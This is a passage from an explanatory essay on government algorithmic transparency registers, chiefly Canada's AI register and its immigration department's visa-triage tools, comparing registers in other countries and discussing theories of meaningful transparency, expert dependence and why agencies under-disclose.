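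The entries also seldom describe staff training or the mistakes a system might make. Some openly call a system a pilot. Others emphasise speed and accuracy, such as the entry for a tool that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", which doesn't explain the criteria. Staff have to notice a tool's mistakes, and without this information the public can't tell how well prepared they are to do so.

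Chinook does not appear in the register by name. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another name, but IRCC's position that it is not AI could also explain its absence. Whether a tool counts as AI is a poor guide to whether it affects people. Horizon did bookkeeping and Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, so a register limited to AI could have left both out.

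Published assessments are even rarer. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools in Canada, of which only 4% had a publicly available government assessment. Departments didn't necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because some tools, such as one that translates emails, may not need an assessment. But someone who finds a worrying entry in the register will usually have no assessment to consult.

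The government says the register is partly meant to reduce duplication and help departments find ways to work more efficiently. Short technical entries suit this purpose, because an official looking for a translation tool mainly needs to know which department already has one and who supplied it. Departments do share tools, and several have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the telecommunications regulator. The register is also a first version, which the government labelled a "Minimum Viable Product". It would be unfair to expect it to work like an appeal system. But the government also presents it as a transparency measure, and the omissions matter more for that purpose.

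### Registers in other countries

Most governments require less disclosure than Canada's does. Adams and colleagues examined 135 countries and found that only 18%, or about 24, required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. This was the worst result of any indicator in their index. More countries, 58%, had some framework on AI transparency in general. The figures run to the end of September 2025 and count requirements, so they don't measure whether anyone reads the disclosures.

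Canada's directive and the British requirement that central government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard are both administrative policies, so a department that publishes nothing breaks a policy rather than a statute. The Dutch Open Government Act gives the public a legal right to government information, including information about algorithmic decisions. Adams and colleagues describe the Dutch register as an inventory of all government algorithms, but even a complete list can be out of date, as Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check is.

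Colombia's written rules go further. A binding directive from September 2025 requires state bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer. It sets stricter duties for high-impact systems and provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. Such a rule might have saved Civio several years. The directive was too recent for the index to show how well it works.

### Who can act on the information

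The Reddit users' experience fits an old distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Disclosure is nominal if the people it is meant for cannot understand or use it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) builds on this distinction with three conditions for meaningful transparency. It must be technically possible to produce the information, the information must relate to people's lives, and they must be able to act on it.

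IRCC could easily meet the first condition by publishing its decision tree, but the tree would not meet the second for the traveller who asked how much money was enough. The third is harder to meet for visa applicants than for most people. Murray-Rust and colleagues list several ways information can lead to change: a law can force an organisation to act, bad publicity can embarrass it, and users can leave for another service or demand a say in how it treats them. Nobody else issues Canadian visas, and most applicants can't vote in Canada. They depend on the courts, publicity and people inside the country who will take up their cause.

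Acting on published information takes skill, time and usually standing, which is the legal right to bring a case or demand an answer. A refused applicant can challenge her own refusal, but she may have only weeks before her trip and may not know how to read an impact assessment. A researcher can read the assessment and compare hundreds of register entries, but can't challenge a stranger's refusal. An immigration lawyer has the skill and, through a client, the standing, but the client is paying to win one case, not to audit the model. A parliamentary committee or an auditor could have the skill, time and standing if somebody gave them a reason to look. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, notes that 28 of the 135 countries have independent oversight bodies for AI.

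So the same information can be useful to some people and not to others. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of a freedom-of-information request, which is opaque to many individuals but useful to a committed group that knows how to interpret the reply. The journalists in Rotterdam were such a group.

Their three conditions come from a conceptual argument, and nobody has yet tested whether disclosures that meet them lead to better decisions. If an agency applied them with only ordinary applicants in mind, it might withhold technical records that an auditor needs. An agency would do better to ask what each kind of reader could do with a document. IRCC could then give applicants clearer reasons for refusals, lawyers the record of how their client's application was sorted, and researchers the approval rates and waiting times in each tier.

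Some remedies don't require much understanding of the system. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe systems that would let people correct a fact and have the decision made again, or ask for a human to decide instead. Correcting a fact would help a visa applicant whose income IRCC had misread. Asking for a human decision would add little, because a person already makes every refusal.

### Depending on experts

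More disclosure can also give power to the wrong people. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the public can't interpret technical details without experts, who often come from the companies that built the systems. These experts decide what to simplify or leave out, and they make judgments about fairness that voters never authorized them to make. The public can end up depending on the experts as well as on the officials the experts were supposed to help it control.

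Counterfactual explanations avoid most of the technical detail, but Pamuk thinks they create another kind of dependence. An applicant for a residence permit might learn that she would qualify with more savings, no dependents or more days in the country. This tells her how to get the permit, but it also lets the state direct her private life through a program she cannot question. The objection is strong when the advice concerns her children but weaker for the transit traveller, who would probably have been glad to hear that he needed another C$500.

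Pamuk proposes that officials justify the whole system to the public. They would have to explain why they chose its goal, how well it achieves that goal, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. People could then judge the answers by political standards without first understanding the model. For the visa model, IRCC might have to explain why it measures success by speed (if it does), how often the model's automatic findings are wrong, and whether applicants from some countries wait longer because of the sorting.

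These questions are better suited to public debate than the structure of a decision tree. But officials could present the numbers in the answers selectively, so somebody would still need the data and the skill to check them. Pamuk accepts that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Under her proposal, experts would test a claim that the public understands instead of having to explain the model to them.

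Another difficulty is that the visa model mainly affects foreigners, whereas she wants to give power to citizens. Canadian voters may be content with a system that is fast for them, even if it is slow for other people's relatives. Her opening example has the same problem. In March 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups, and the press reported 1,400 revoked visas within about six weeks. A public justification might have exposed weaknesses in the policy, but the students would have needed American voters or courts to act on those weaknesses.

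### Why agencies disclose too little

Officials also have their own reasons for choosing what to publish. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* treats agencies as agents of the public, who act on its behalf but may pursue their own interests when it can't see what they are doing. An immigration department under pressure to clear a backlog may care more about speed than about mistaken refusals, which are harder to see. If it chooses what to disclose, it will tend to publish information about speed. The emphasis on efficiency in Canada's register is consistent with this, but busy officials filling in a form might produce the same result without trying to hide anything.

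The article therefore argues that outsiders should test claims that secrecy is necessary. It identifies four conditions for a serious risk of gaming: the system must rely on imperfect signs of what it is meant to measure, people must be able to change those signs, changing them must be worthwhile, and the change must make people look more eligible without making them so. A visa applicant who borrows money for a week to raise her bank balance meets all four conditions, but one who saves the money does not meet the last, because she can pay for her trip.

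Agencies cite the risk of gaming even where it hardly applies. New York City assigns pupils to schools partly by random numbers, and officials have defended keeping the process from parents by citing gaming and trade secrets, although parents can't alter a random number the city generated. Trade secrecy is also a weak argument when a government built the system itself or paid a company to build it to order, because the public has already paid for the invention. It is stronger for products that a company developed at its own expense and sells to many customers.

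To limit agencies' discretion, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes that disclosure start with error rates, which reveal little that would help someone cheat or copy the system. If the errors fall mostly on one group, or mostly in one direction, the agency would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. This is hard to apply to visa refusals because IRCC can find out whether visitors it admitted overstayed, but nobody knows how many of those it refused would have gone home on time. IRCC could have a second officer decide a random sample of applications without seeing the first result. That would at least show how often officers disagree, and whether they disagree more about some nationalities.

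Publication also carries risks, but they are reasons to edit a disclosure rather than withhold it. If the border agency revealed how closely two names must match before SSAName3 raises a flag, a smuggler could try different spellings. Explaining what officers do after a match would carry less risk and be more useful to innocent travellers. Visa results by nationality could identify people if only three citizens of a small country had applied, but IRCC could combine small countries into larger groups.

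Staff time is harder to avoid. If updating an entry took two hours every three months, Canada's 409 entries would take about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees and a small expense for a federal government. Testing hundreds of systems for bias would cost far more and require statistical skills that many departments may not have. It would make sense to test systems that affect individuals first, and to keep the entries for translation and transcription tools short.

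These burdens would be easier to justify with good evidence that registers improve the systems they list. Neither the two Canadian studies nor the global index report a case in which someone read a published entry and got a system changed, but none of them set out to find one, and Canada's register was only months old when researchers analysed it. The visa model's peer review produced a documented exchange in which IRCC considered more complex models and kept the readable one, but that exchange was between two public bodies. Amsterdam removed age from its fraud model after objections from an advisory council to which it had presented the plan, not from readers of a register.
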